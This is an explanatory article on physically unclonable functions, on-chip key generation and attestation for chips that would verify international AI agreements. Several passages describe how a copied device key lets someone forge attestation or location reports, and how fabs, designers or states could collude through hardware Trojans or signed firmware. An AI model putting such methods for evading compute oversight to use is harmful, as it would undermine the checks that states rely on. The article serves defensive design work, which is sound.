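# Physically unclonable functions and on-chip key generation: keeping a chip's secret key from the fab that made it

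## Why it matters who knows a chip's key

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing differences between chips. Two chips with the same design from the same production line give different outputs, and nobody chooses those outputs. A chip can turn its PUF's output into a secret key and sign statements about itself with that key. According to *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* (2024), Pappu proposed "physical one-way functions" in 2001, and Gassend and colleagues wrote of "physical random functions" in 2002.

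Proposals for international agreements on AI are a newer reason for interest. Several rely on a verification module, a chip or sealed unit that reports on AI hardware under the agreement. Anyone who knows the module's key can forge its reports. Workers at the factory that makes the chip, called a fab or foundry, have the earliest chance to learn the key, and the fab may be in a rival country.

### Keys, signatures and attestation

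A device key is a long secret number that belongs to one chip. This private key stays inside the chip, but anyone can have the public key that matches it. The chip uses the private key and a message to compute a signature, a short string of digits that depends on both. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature and the message belong together. Nobody can produce a signature that passes this check without the private key.

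In elliptic-curve signatures, a common family, the private key is a random whole number d, typically about 256 bits long. The public key is Q = dG, where G is a fixed, public point on a curve and dG means d copies of G added together by the curve's own rule of addition. A computer can calculate Q from d in well under a second, but nobody has published a practical way to calculate d from Q on an ordinary computer. Security therefore depends on d being unpredictable. Anyone who can narrow d to a small enough set of candidates, say a million, can find it by computing dG for each one until the result matches the published Q.

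Attestation is the main use of such a key in verification. It means that a chip signs a statement about what it is and what software it runs, so that someone far away can decide whether to trust it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure for secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that even the owner of the machine cannot look into. While the enclave starts up, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software before running it. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if a single bit of the file changes.) The person who wants to check the chip sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before. The chip puts the hashes and the nonce into a report and signs it. The person at the other end then checks four things:

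- the signature fits the public key;
- a certificate from the maker covers that public key;
- the nonce is the one they sent, so the report is not a recording of an old one;
- the hashes match the software they expected.

In a real evaluation, Trask and colleagues ran a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, against private test prompts inside an Nvidia H100 enclave on Google's cloud. The evaluators did not want Google to see the prompts, and Google did not want the evaluators to see the model. Under the procedure, each side releases its data only after its own checks on the attestation report succeed. The security of this arrangement depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into the chip. Trask and colleagues say that if those secrets leak, the root of trust is broken.

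Anyone else who has a copy of the private key can forge a report on an ordinary laptop. They list the hashes of the approved software, add the nonce they have just received, and sign. All four checks pass, because they establish only that the signer holds the key. The nonce doesn't prevent the forgery, since the forger answers live. Meanwhile, the real chip may be running different software or sitting in a crate. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call the confidentiality of the signing key "vital" for this reason in *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document for attestation.

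The same trick defeats reports about where a chip is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a scheme in which a chip answers signed challenges from servers at known places, and the delay in each answer gives an estimate of the chip's distance from the server. An owner who can read out the key and load it onto a second chip can leave the second in the permitted country and take the first anywhere.

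Someone who copies a chip's attestation key can impersonate the chip, and other people may then send their secrets to the impostor. In the enclaves that Trask and colleagues describe, the impostor still cannot read what the real chip is computing, because the chip's memory is encrypted with a separate key that is new at every start.

### Between rival states

Trask and colleagues' guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the hardware manufacturer collude. The assumption that they will not is fair between companies but much weaker between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers cases in which designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all work together against the verifier as part of a coordinated government effort. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) similarly points out that nothing in the protocol of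 existing attestation systems prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations for a fake device and adding it to a network, possibly undetected.

A state that makes its own verification modules could keep copies of their keys and sign false reports that a data centre is following the rules. If a state buys its modules from a rival, the rival could forge reports that make a compliant data centre look like a violator. Many states would have to buy their modules. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain concentrated in a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States. TSMC fabricates the chips, Nvidia designs them and ASML makes some of the manufacturing equipment. An agreement needs keys that neither the inspecting state nor the inspected state knows, and both states must believe that neither knows them.

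It is hard to convince people that a design is secure even when anyone can read it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect people to suspect subtle weaknesses that a reviewer would miss. They recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American standards, the DES cipher and Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random bits used to make keys.

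China has already put questions of this sort to a foreign chip maker in public. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that the company sells in China. The regulator's statement, which TRT World carried in English, said American AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips have mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the "backdoor security risks". A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a system or control it. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) also mentioned that some US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration had let H20 sales to China resume, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia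 over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, so a commercial or diplomatic motive is also possible. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* says that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

By November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) had reported that researchers found signs of Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips that US export rules restrict, in Chinese AI models. The H20 complaint was a separate matter and concerned tracking and shutdown rather than keys. But a state that already suspects a chip maker will give little weight to its denials, or to a promise that it kept no copies of the keys.

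The most developed proposal for hardware that rivals could both accept is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that go in and out. It can then sign a claim such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train" without revealing the model or even the exact amount. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper response wipes the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the claims. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking the AI chip from running without a licence, and a group of states could hold the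 power to change those rules. The design would be open source, and all parties would monitor the supply chain.

FlexHEG is still mostly a plan. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates it as requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. That may be slightly harsh, since Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention an early prototype that measures a chip's power use, though it is far from the full design. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the main difficulties will probably be the secure processor and the tamper-proof enclosure, and the key depends on both. Petrie and Aarne require, among other things, that nobody can falsify a claim with a stolen key, that the guarantee processor has a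 secure source of random numbers, and that third parties who trust neither its designer nor its manufacturer can audit it.

Baker and colleagues discuss this last situation in an appendix. They note that much hardware-security research treats the company that manufactures or assembles a chip as untrusted, and that distrusting the designer as well adds further problems. One is key management for hardware security modules, the dedicated units that hold private keys. The two challenges they identify are generating the keys securely and making sure that the designer does not abuse its usual authority to sign firmware updates.

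The firmware problem would remain even if the device key were perfectly secret. Firmware is the low-level software that runs a chip. Chips with secure boot run only firmware that has the right signature, which normally comes from the designer. A dishonest designer could therefore sign an update that makes the chip sign false reports with its own genuine key, and the chip would install it. A PUF doesn't prevent this, because the designer never has to learn the device key.

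Baker and colleagues think this requires secure key revocation, in which the parties stop trusting a signing key and no longer accept signatures made with it. They point out that revocation is a common function of cryptographic systems, so a stolen key need not be a permanent weakness. They are right, but revocation begins only when somebody notices a problem. An update that the designer signs openly may reveal the problem. Petrie and Aarne describe a stronger arrangement for updates, in which the guarantee processor accepts a change only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have authorised it, so the designer's signature alone would not suffice.

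The theft of a device key is harder to recover from, because a copy made secretly at the factory leaves no trace on the chip, so nobody has a reason to revoke the key. Baker and colleagues name secure key generation as a challenge in that passage but don't propose a method for it.

### How a key gets into a chip

A chip can get its secret key in three ways. The maker can inject it, using a machine in the factory that generates the key and writes it into the chip. Birkholz and colleagues observe that the key must then exist unencrypted somewhere along the way, whether inside a secure chip or just in a locked building. The chip can also generate the key itself with a true random number generator (TRNG), a circuit that turns physical noise into new random bits each time it runs. It then stores the key in one-time memory, made of on-chip fuses or antifuses that hold their value without power.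 Apple's Secure Enclave uses a TRNG in this role, according to Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*. Finally, the chip can use a physically unclonable function (PUF) to regenerate the same key at each start, so it never has to store the key.

Injecting a key lets the maker keep a copy, and the finished chip looks the same whether or not the maker kept one. According to Ansari, the H100, which Trask and colleagues used in their evaluation, relies on keys that Nvidia fuses onto it at manufacture. With a TRNG or a PUF, the chip can generate its private key internally and keep it there. Birkholz and colleagues say the problem "may lessen" in that case. The public key still has to get from the chip to whoever endorses it (signs a statement that it belongs to a genuine chip) without anyone substituting their own key on the way.

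How well on-chip key generation keeps a key from the fab depends on what the fab is willing to do. An honest-but-curious fab builds the chip as designed but tries to learn its secrets. It may read out whatever it can during testing, keep records, and study its own process data. A malicious fab may also secretly change the design. The designers of Sanctum, an earlier secure processor, gave it a PUF and assumed an honest-but-curious manufacturer. Bellemare contrasts this with the harder goal of a chip that is safe even if its manufacturer is malicious.

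PUFs were meant to keep keys from an honest-but-curious fab. Bellemare quotes an early description of a silicon PUF whose aim was a "manufacturer resistant" circuit. The argument is that the fab can neither predict nor control the tiny variations that produce the key, so it learns nothing about the key by building the chip. Keeping keys from even this seemingly mild opponent also guards against other leaks. A court or an intelligence service can order a company to hand over its key database, a thief can steal it, and an employee can sell it, but none of them can get keys from a company that never had them.

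This argument assumes that the fab builds the PUF in the design, but a malicious fab need not do so. It could put in a circuit that looks similar from outside and gives outputs the fab can compute, or leave the PUF alone and add a hidden path that leaks the key. Bellemare lists the assumptions behind today's enclaves, including that the secret does not leak during manufacture and that the manufacturer has built what the designer drew. A PUF helps with the first of these but not the second, which has to be checked by inspecting the chip, and that is hard. Ilhan and colleagues surveyed the available checks in 2026 and, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) reports, found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The threats include hardware Trojans (hidden changes to a circuit that serve an attacker) made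 by altering only the chemical doping of transistors, and the swapping of a whole die inside its package. No software patch can repair either one after the chip is in use. The same paper responds by proposing a design in which the parties never have to trust the same processor.

PUFs come in two kinds, strong and weak. A strong PUF accepts a very large number of inputs, called challenges, and gives an output, called a response, to each. An outside party can record some of these challenge-response pairs and later recognise the chip by repeating the challenges and comparing the responses. A weak PUF has very few such pairs, often just one fixed reading, and its output stays inside the chip. The names are misleading because they refer to the number of pairs, not to security. Bellemare notes that attackers have repeatedly broken strong PUFs, mainly by training machine-learning models on their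 responses, and that these attacks don't work on weak PUFs, which have too few responses to learn from. Weak PUFs are already in wide commercial use, especially in small internet-connected devices. Key generation uses weak PUFs because the chip needs the same secret bits at every start and no outsider needs to see them.

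## Where the random bits come from

A weak PUF must give a different reading on every chip but nearly the same reading each time a given chip starts. The differences between chips come from small irregularities that appear whenever a fab makes transistors, even if it follows the same design exactly.

### What varies in manufacture

A transistor is an electrical switch. Current flows through its channel when the voltage on its gate rises above a level called the threshold voltage. A very thin layer of insulating oxide separates the gate from the channel.

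The fab adjusts the threshold by shooting foreign atoms, called dopants, into the silicon. It controls the average dose, but each atom comes to rest in a random place, so two neighbouring transistors contain slightly different numbers of dopants in different places. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) lists this random dopant fluctuation among the sources of PUF behaviour, along with line-edge roughness, the slight raggedness in the printed lines that form the gates, which makes some gates longer than others.

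Most advanced chips since the 16 nm generation use FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a thin upright fin. (Labels such as "16 nm" refer to generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.) *Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2023) lists four main sources of variation in these transistors: channel length, fin thickness, oxide thickness and the gate's work function, a property of the gate material that shifts the threshold voltage. The paper's simulations assume a standard deviation of 4% for each of the first three and 1.3% for the work function.

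Some variation is global, meaning that it is about the same over a large area. For example, a whole region of a wafer may have slightly thicker oxide. Local variation differs from one transistor to the next. A PUF should depend on local variation, because a fab can measure a global shift on a few test structures and then know it for every chip nearby. PUF circuits therefore usually compare two neighbouring parts with the same design. A disturbance that affects both parts equally, such as a change in temperature, then cancels out to some extent (Delvaux, 2017, *Security Analysis of PUF-Based Key Generation and Entity Authentication*).

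A fab in normal production cannot choose the local variation, because it doesn't make transistors one at a time. One exposure prints the pattern of a whole chip, and one implantation step treats the entire wafer. Changing the settings shifts the average for millions of transistors, but the scatter around that average stays random. *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Fuctions* says it is easy to create a random PUF "but hard to create a specific one". The same paper concludes that nobody needs to trust the manufacturer, but that could be true only if the fab is honest-but-curious. *Integration of Physically Unclonable Functions (PUFs) in CMOS* (Willsch, 2019) points out that the security of a PUF depends on how it is built, while a cipher typically relies on a hard mathematical problem regardless of the hardware.

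### Four circuits

The most common PUF uses SRAM, the fast memory found on almost every processor. An SRAM cell holds one bit in two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair has two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1. Without power, the cell is in neither state. As the supply voltage rises, both inverters begin to switch on. The one whose transistors are stronger or turn on earlier drives the other to the opposite output, and the cell quickly settles into one of the two states. The chip reads the memory before any software writes to it, and each cell supplies one bit.

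This works only after the memory has lost power. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, note that an ordinary reset of an ARM microcontroller generally leaves the memory powered, so the old contents stay in place. They also say that the chip must overwrite the start-up values after use, or other software could read them.

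A ring oscillator is a loop with an odd number of inverters. A signal that goes around once comes back inverted, so the loop never settles and its output keeps switching between 0 and 1. How fast it switches depends on the delay of each inverter. The chip runs two identically designed loops for the same time, counts the switches in each, and outputs 1 if the first is faster and 0 if the second is.

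With m oscillators there are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, but the comparisons are not all independent. If A is faster than B and B is faster than C, then A must be faster than C, so the third comparison adds no information. Together, the comparisons reveal only the order of the oscillators from fastest to slowest, and there are m! possible orders. Sixteen oscillators allow 120 comparisons, but these hold at most log₂(16!), or about 44 bits. A designer can avoid this redundancy by using each oscillator in only one pair, which gives m/2 bits. The designer can also divide the oscillators into groups and compare only the fastest and slowest in each, which gives fewer bits but makes noise less likely to flip them.

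The arbiter PUF compares two delays directly. A rising signal enters two paths at the same moment, and both pass through a series of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the two signals go straight on or cross over. An arbiter at the end outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first.

Delvaux describes each stage by its effect on the time difference between the signals. If the challenge bit is 0, the stage adds a small fixed amount to the difference. If the bit is 1, the signals swap paths, so the stage reverses the sign of the difference and then adds another fixed amount. With three stages and the challenge 0, 1, 0, the first stage might add 3 picoseconds. The second might reverse that to −3 and add 1, giving −2. If the third adds −2, the final difference is −4 and the output is 0. With the challenge 0, 0, 0, the second stage might add 2 instead, so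 the differences would be 3, 5 and 3, and the output would be 1.

A 64-stage arbiter PUF accepts 2⁶⁴ challenges, which makes it a strong PUF. But only 128 fixed delay differences, two per stage, determine all its responses, so an attacker can learn to predict them.

The fourth circuit uses the gate oxide. Typically, the chip applies a voltage far above normal to two identical transistors. Current leaks through the oxide and damages it, faster where the layer is thinner or has more defects. Eventually a conducting path forms through the oxide of one transistor. The voltage across both then drops, so the other stays intact. The chip later checks which transistor conducts and reads that as 1 or 0. *Types of physical unclonable function*, an encyclopedia-style article, attributes the randomness to natural unevenness in the oxide.

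The oxide bit doesn't exist when the wafer leaves the production line. It is created when somebody applies the stress, and is then permanent, like a blown fuse, which makes it very stable. Abideen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Orientation on the Bias of SRAM-Based PUFs*, cite a 40 nm design of this type by Chuang and colleagues, with a reported error rate of 0% before correction. Because the stress creates the bit, whoever controls that step has an opportunity that doesn't arise with SRAM.

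### Why some cells are unreliable

A simple model explains most of the errors in SRAM. A cell gives 1 if m + e is above zero and 0 if it is below, where m is the fixed mismatch between the cell's two inverters and e is the noise during that power-up. The noise comes largely from the random motion of electrons and is different each time.

The bit flips when the noise is larger than the mismatch and points the other way. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A cell with no mismatch is equally likely to give 0 or 1, so it has no correct value. If the mismatch equals σ, the chance of a flip is 16%. At 2σ it is 2.3%, and at 3σ about 0.1%.

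Most cells are much further from zero than that. If mismatch also follows a bell curve across the cells, with standard deviation s, the average error rate is arctan(σ/s)/π. When s is ten times σ, the rate is 3.2%. About 8% of the cells then have a mismatch within σ of zero, and they cause almost four fifths of the errors.

Zeinzinger and colleagues found the same division in 100 readings of one memory, where most cells gave the same value every time and the rest gave a mixture. In *DUFT*, Imam, Zafar and Munir (2026) record each chip's unstable cells in a mask and leave them out of the PUF. Kudva, Sinangil and colleagues (2024) report in *High-Density and Low-Power PUF Designs in 5nm* that this kind of masking cut error rates by factors of 23 and 39.

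Delvaux, who uses a fuller version of this model, warns against assuming that every bit has the same error rate. Treating the noise in different cells as independent can also mislead. Imam and colleagues switched Cypress memory chips on 10,000 times and counted the errors that remained after masking, in blocks of 512 addresses. The worst chip averaged 4.4 errors per block. The counts varied about twice as much as they would if cells flipped independently, and about five times as much on a second type of chip. Errors therefore come in clusters, and a designer who plans only for the average will sometimes see far more errors than expected.

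### Measuring a PUF's quality

Most of the usual measures count differences between readings. The Hamming distance HD(a, b) is the number of positions in which two bit strings a and b differ. For k chips with n-bit readings, rᵢ is the reading of chip i.

- Uniqueness is the average of HD(rᵢ, rⱼ)/n over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs of chips. The ideal is 50%, the value for independent coin tosses.
- The bit error rate is the average of HD(rᵢ, rᵢ′)/n, where rᵢ is a chip's first reading and rᵢ′ is a later one. Reliability is 100% minus this rate, so the ideal is 100%.
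- Uniformity is the share of ones in a single chip's reading: the sum of its bits divided by n. The ideal is again 50%.
- Bit-aliasing is the share of chips that have a 1 at one given position, also ideally 50%.

Min-entropy measures secrecy more directly, based on an attacker's best single guess. If a bit is 1 with probability p, the attacker guesses the more likely value and is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The min-entropy is H = −log₂ max(p, 1 − p), the formula that *Designing Short-Stage CDC-XPUFs* (2024) also uses. Min-entropy is 1 for a fair bit, 0.74 for p = 0.6, and 0.42 for p = 0.75.

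Good scores on the simpler measures don't guarantee secrecy. If every chip gave the reading 010101…, uniformity would be a perfect 50% and anybody could guess every bit. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) cautions against treating uniformity as a complete measure of entropy, and notes that adding the entropies of single bits assumes the bits are independent. If one cell always copied its neighbour, each would have a full bit of min-entropy by itself, but the pair would have only one.

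Delvaux proves that even an ideally manufactured arbiter PUF with 64 stages has at most 197 bits of min-entropy, however many challenges it answers. The designers of an earlier key generator had assumed 1,785 bits, and Delvaux concludes that its 128-bit keys were insecure.

Three studies show roughly how well SRAM performs in real chips. Imam and colleagues tested 32 Cypress memory chips and 28 boards with an STM32F407 microcontroller. Zeinzinger and colleagues tested 14 boards for each of two related microcontrollers at three temperatures and compared every reading with a reference reading taken at 25 °C. Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues covered newer technology in *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs*, measuring the memories of an Nvidia, an NXP and a Xilinx chip in 2022.

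| Chip | Source | Bit error rate | Uniqueness | Min-entropy per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cypress CY62256 | Imam and colleagues | 2.5% | 41.0% | 0.38 |
| STM32F407 | Imam and colleagues | 3.7% | 42.2% | 0.45 |
| STM32F401RE, 90 nm | Zeinzinger and colleagues | 3.9% at 25 °C, 5.4% at 50 °C | slightly below the F446RE | not given |
| STM32F446RE, 90 nm | Zeinzinger and colleagues | 4.2% at 25 °C, 7.7% at 50 °C | close to 50% | not given |
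| Nvidia, 16 nm | Masoumian and colleagues | up to 14% | not given | not given |
| NXP, 14 nm | Masoumian and colleagues | up to 10% | not given | not given |
| Xilinx, 7 nm | Masoumian and colleagues | up to 11% | not given | not given |

The error rates aren't directly comparable, because the last three are the worst results over a range of temperatures. Delvaux says that published rates below 5% typically come from tests that leave out disturbances such as heat, and that 5% to 20% is usual when tests include them. PUFs still work on FinFET chips. In the 2022 study, temperature made little difference, apparently because heat increases both the mismatch and the noise. Several of the researchers worked for Intrinsic ID, which sells SRAM PUFs, but their figures are not flattering enough to seem promotional.

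Zeinzinger and colleagues tested two STM32 models from the same product family and 90 nm generation. At 50 °C, one was much noisier than the other, with a worst reading of 11.4%, but the researchers could not explain why. A designer therefore has to measure the exact chip being used.

The low uniqueness in Imam and colleagues' results reduces secrecy more than it seems to. If every position favours either 0 or 1 and takes that value with the same probability p, two chips differ on average in a share 2p(1 − p) of positions. A uniqueness of 41% then corresponds to p = 0.71, or a min-entropy of only about 0.49 bits per position. Average bit-aliasing doesn't show this bias, because positions that lean towards 1 offset those that lean towards 0. It was 48% for the Cypress chips, which is close to ideal.

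Imam and colleagues attribute the low estimate to a poor sample of chips that share common variations. The small number of chips also lowers it a little, since even fair cells would average about 0.82 in a sample of 32. The choice of estimator creates more uncertainty. When they applied ten standard estimators from the US standards body NIST to the Cypress data, the results ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 bits per cell, and they prudently adopted the lowest. At 0.38, a 256-bit key needs at least 674 cells before any allowance for error correction, a tiny part of a memory with about 262,000. A designer who knows the min-entropy is low can therefore compensate by using more cells.

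Delvaux thinks it may be infeasible to prove a lower bound on the min-entropy of any real silicon PUF. Researchers can estimate an upper bound by running the readings through a compression program. If 1,000 bits shrink to 800 on average, the min-entropy is at most about 800. A better-informed attacker might still find a pattern that the program missed. The fab is well placed to find such a pattern because it knows the layout and the process and has seen many more chips than anyone else.

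### Bias that nobody intended

One kind of pattern comes from the chip's layout. In the model, every cell in some region has the same small offset added to its random mismatch. Even a modest offset causes bias, a tendency of PUF bits towards 0 or towards 1. An offset a fifth as large as the typical mismatch (0.2s) raises the share of ones from 50% to 58%.

Abideen and colleagues put eleven SRAM blocks on a 65 nm test chip and measured 50 copies of the chip, switching each on ten times. The blocks had several orientations; designers often rotate or mirror a memory block to make the wiring easier. The start-up values contained stripes, for example 16 bits that leaned towards 0 followed by 16 that leaned towards 1. In two of the orientations the stripes were reversed. Two blocks with the same design, one rotated by 90 degrees and the other by 270, leaned in opposite directions. The block's location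 on the chip and the type of memory cell did not affect the direction.

After allowing for the stripes, the researchers found a share of ones between 0.39 and 0.62 and a min-entropy between 0.69 and 1 bit per cell. They suggest that rotation reverses the cells relative to some directional effect in manufacture, possibly in the doping, but did not test this. All 50 chips came from one wafer, so another fab's process could behave differently.

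In FinFET chips, Masoumian, Maes and colleagues found stripes that changed with temperature. On the 7 nm Xilinx chip, the stripes alternated every 32 bits. As the chip warmed from 0 °C to 45 °C, the share of ones rose towards 0.58 in the even stripes and fell towards 0.42 in the odd ones. The 14 nm NXP chip had a similar pattern every 64 bits, but the effect of temperature levelled off above about 15 °C. Uniformity would not reveal these patterns, because the two sets average out to roughly one half.

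They trace the bias to the power supply. In a common layout, the two inverters of a cell draw current from different supply wires. If one wire has slightly more resistance, its inverter starts more slowly. Neighbouring cells are often mirror images of each other, which would explain why the direction of the bias alternates. Warmer transistors carry more current while the supply voltage rises, so the difference between the wires matters more.

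To test this, the researchers simulated cells with extra resistance and capacitance on one side. Raising the resistance from 25 to 500 ohms increased the bias, and so did shortening the ramp-up time, which is how long the supply takes to reach full voltage. The share of ones stayed at about one half with a ramp-up time of 50 microseconds, but moved away from one half as the time fell towards 1 microsecond. The simulations matched the measured trends but not the exact values, and the researchers had chosen the resistance and capacitance to fit those trends. The explanation is plausible, but the ramp-up result comes only from simulation because the researchers couldn't vary the ramp-up time on the real chips.

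It suggests two remedies, a slower ramp-up and a layout that connects both inverters to the same wire. Other designs the team examined had no such stripes, so the stripes aren't inevitable in FinFET technology.

Bias on this scale reduces a key's effective length but doesn't reveal the key. If each of 256 cells is 58% likely to have the value an attacker expects, and the cells are otherwise independent, the best guess at all of them succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2²⁰¹. The key becomes vulnerable when a designer counts those cells as 256 full bits and then publishes error-correction data that uses up the security margin. This estimate doesn't cover a fab that adds an offset on purpose.

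### From optical tokens to products

Pappu's 2001 device was an optical token with randomly scattered particles inside. Gassend and colleagues built a silicon version in 2002, using a ring oscillator whose path the challenge could change. Lee and colleagues then developed the arbiter PUF. Delvaux writes that Layman and colleagues were the first to propose using ordinary SRAM, and that two other groups, led by Guajardo and Holcomb, took up the idea in 2007.

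The European project UNIQUE later compared six kinds of PUF on a single 65 nm chip, and Katzenbeisser and colleagues used compression to set upper limits on the min-entropy of each. Several teams also built PUFs from flip-flops, another kind of storage circuit, and found that the bits were heavily biased, presumably because the circuit is not symmetrical. Hunt-Schroeder's 2025 dissertation, *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*, reports silicon measurements from PUFs in newer 12 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm technology.

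SRAM became the usual commercial choice largely because it needs no special circuit, as Abideen and colleagues observe. The memory blocks that designers already use can also serve as a PUF. Microsemi and NXP have both sold chips with SRAM PUFs. In *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF*, Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons (2026) count more than 1.5 billion devices with the version that their company, Synopsys, licenses to chip makers. Oxide-based designs are also on the market. PUFsecurity (2021) describes one that relies on quantum tunnelling, the leakage of electrons through a very thin insulating layer.

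## Getting the same key every time

A chip's first PUF reading, called enrolment, fixes its secret key. The chip must reproduce exactly the same key at every later start, because even one wrong bit makes it useless. If a single bit of the private key d flips, dG becomes a different point on the curve, and every signature the chip makes fails the check against the enrolled public key. Suh, O'Donnell and colleagues note in *Design and Implementation of the AEGIS Single-Chip Secure Processor* that encryption and message authentication also need every bit of a key to stay constant.

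Raw PUF readings fall far short of this. If 256 cells each have a 3% chance of differing from their first reading, all 256 match about once in 2,400 starts. At 10%, they all match about once in 500 billion starts.

### Heat, voltage and age

Heat raised the error rates of both STM32 microcontrollers in the table above, and it does the same to circuits that compare delays. Suh and colleagues report on a 64-stage arbiter PUF whose repeated readings differed in 0.7% of bits under constant conditions. The rate rose to 4.8% over temperatures from 20 to 70 °C, and to 3.7% when the supply voltage varied by ±2%. It stayed below 9% even with a temperature increase of 100 °C and a voltage variation of 33%.

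SRAM seems less sensitive to voltage. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) reports a negligible effect on three microcontroller boards between 3.125 and 3.50 volts, though that is a narrow range around the nominal 3.25.

These errors disappear when conditions return to normal, but ageing also makes cells less reliable over the years. The main cause is negative bias temperature instability, which raises the threshold voltage of certain transistors while they are switched on. In an SRAM cell, the affected transistor is the one that switched on first at start-up, usually because its threshold was lower. While the cell holds its start-up value, that transistor's threshold rises and its advantage shrinks. The cell becomes more evenly balanced, so its start-up value depends more on noise.

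Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) measured this at normal speed in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*. They switched 16 Arduino boards off and on every 5.4 seconds for two years at room temperature and read each board's memory about 11 million times. The average error rate against the first reading rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, and the worst board ended at 3.25%. Most of the change came early. They explain that it slowed because an unstable cell sometimes starts the other way, which wears the opposite transistor instead.

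In an earlier test on 65 nm chips, which used heat and high voltage to speed up ageing, the figure rose from 5.3% to 7.2% over the same simulated period. Wang and colleagues conclude that accelerated tests overestimate the damage. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the two tests used different chips and a board at room temperature is under little stress.

A verification module in an AI server would be hot and under power nearly all the time, so its later readings would differ from enrolment through both heat and wear. The heat may speed up wear less than one would expect. Under the usual ageing formula, with the constants in *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs*, a chip at 80 °C ages only about 1.6 times as fast as one at 25 °C, while a supply voltage 10% above normal speeds up ageing almost fourfold. In the same formula, the threshold voltage shift grows with the fourth root of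 time, which fits the slowdown on the Arduino boards.

The worst error rate in the earlier table is the Nvidia chip's 14%. Increasing it by about a third, the growth seen in the accelerated test, gives a rough upper estimate of 19%. The designer of a module for a hot server should therefore plan for 15% to 20%, unless tests on the exact chip justify less. Enrolling the module at its working temperature would help, but it must also start correctly when it is cold after a power cut. According to Wang and colleagues, designers can build codes that handle error rates of up to 25%.

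Ageing can also make the start-up values more stable if the memory holds their opposites while the chip runs. The losing transistors then wear, which widens the gap between them and the winning ones. But this keeps the inverted secret in memory whenever the power is on.

### The code-offset method

In error correction, the sender normally encodes a message using a code, which is an agreed list of bit strings called codewords. The codewords differ enough that a few errors cannot turn one into another. A code of length n that carries k bits has 2ᵏ codewords of n bits each. If any two codewords differ in at least d positions, a decoder can correct up to t = (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

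A PUF reading is not a codeword, and nobody can choose it to be one. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes the usual way round this. The chip stores some public helper data at enrolment, which lets the designer apply any suitable code to a reading that has no structure of its own. In the code-offset method, enrolment has four steps:

1. The chip reads n PUF bits, X.
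2. It uses random bits from a TRNG to pick a codeword C.
3. It stores W = X ⊕ C as helper data. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 wherever two strings differ and 0 wherever they agree.
4. It computes a hash of X and uses the result as its key, then erases X and C.

At each later start, the chip recovers X:

1. It takes a new reading, Y = X ⊕ E, where E has a 1 at every error.
2. It computes W ⊕ Y. The two copies of X cancel, which leaves C ⊕ E, a codeword with errors in it.
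3. It decodes this to C, which works if there are at most t errors.
4. It computes W ⊕ C, which is X again, and hashes it.

The simplest code repeats one bit five times, so its only codewords are 00000 and 11111. Suppose the chip reads X = 10110 and picks C = 11111. It stores W = X XOR C = 01001. Later the third cell flips and the chip reads 10010. XORing this reading with W gives 11011, which has four ones and a zero, so the decoder chooses 11111. XORing 11111 with W gives back the original 10110.

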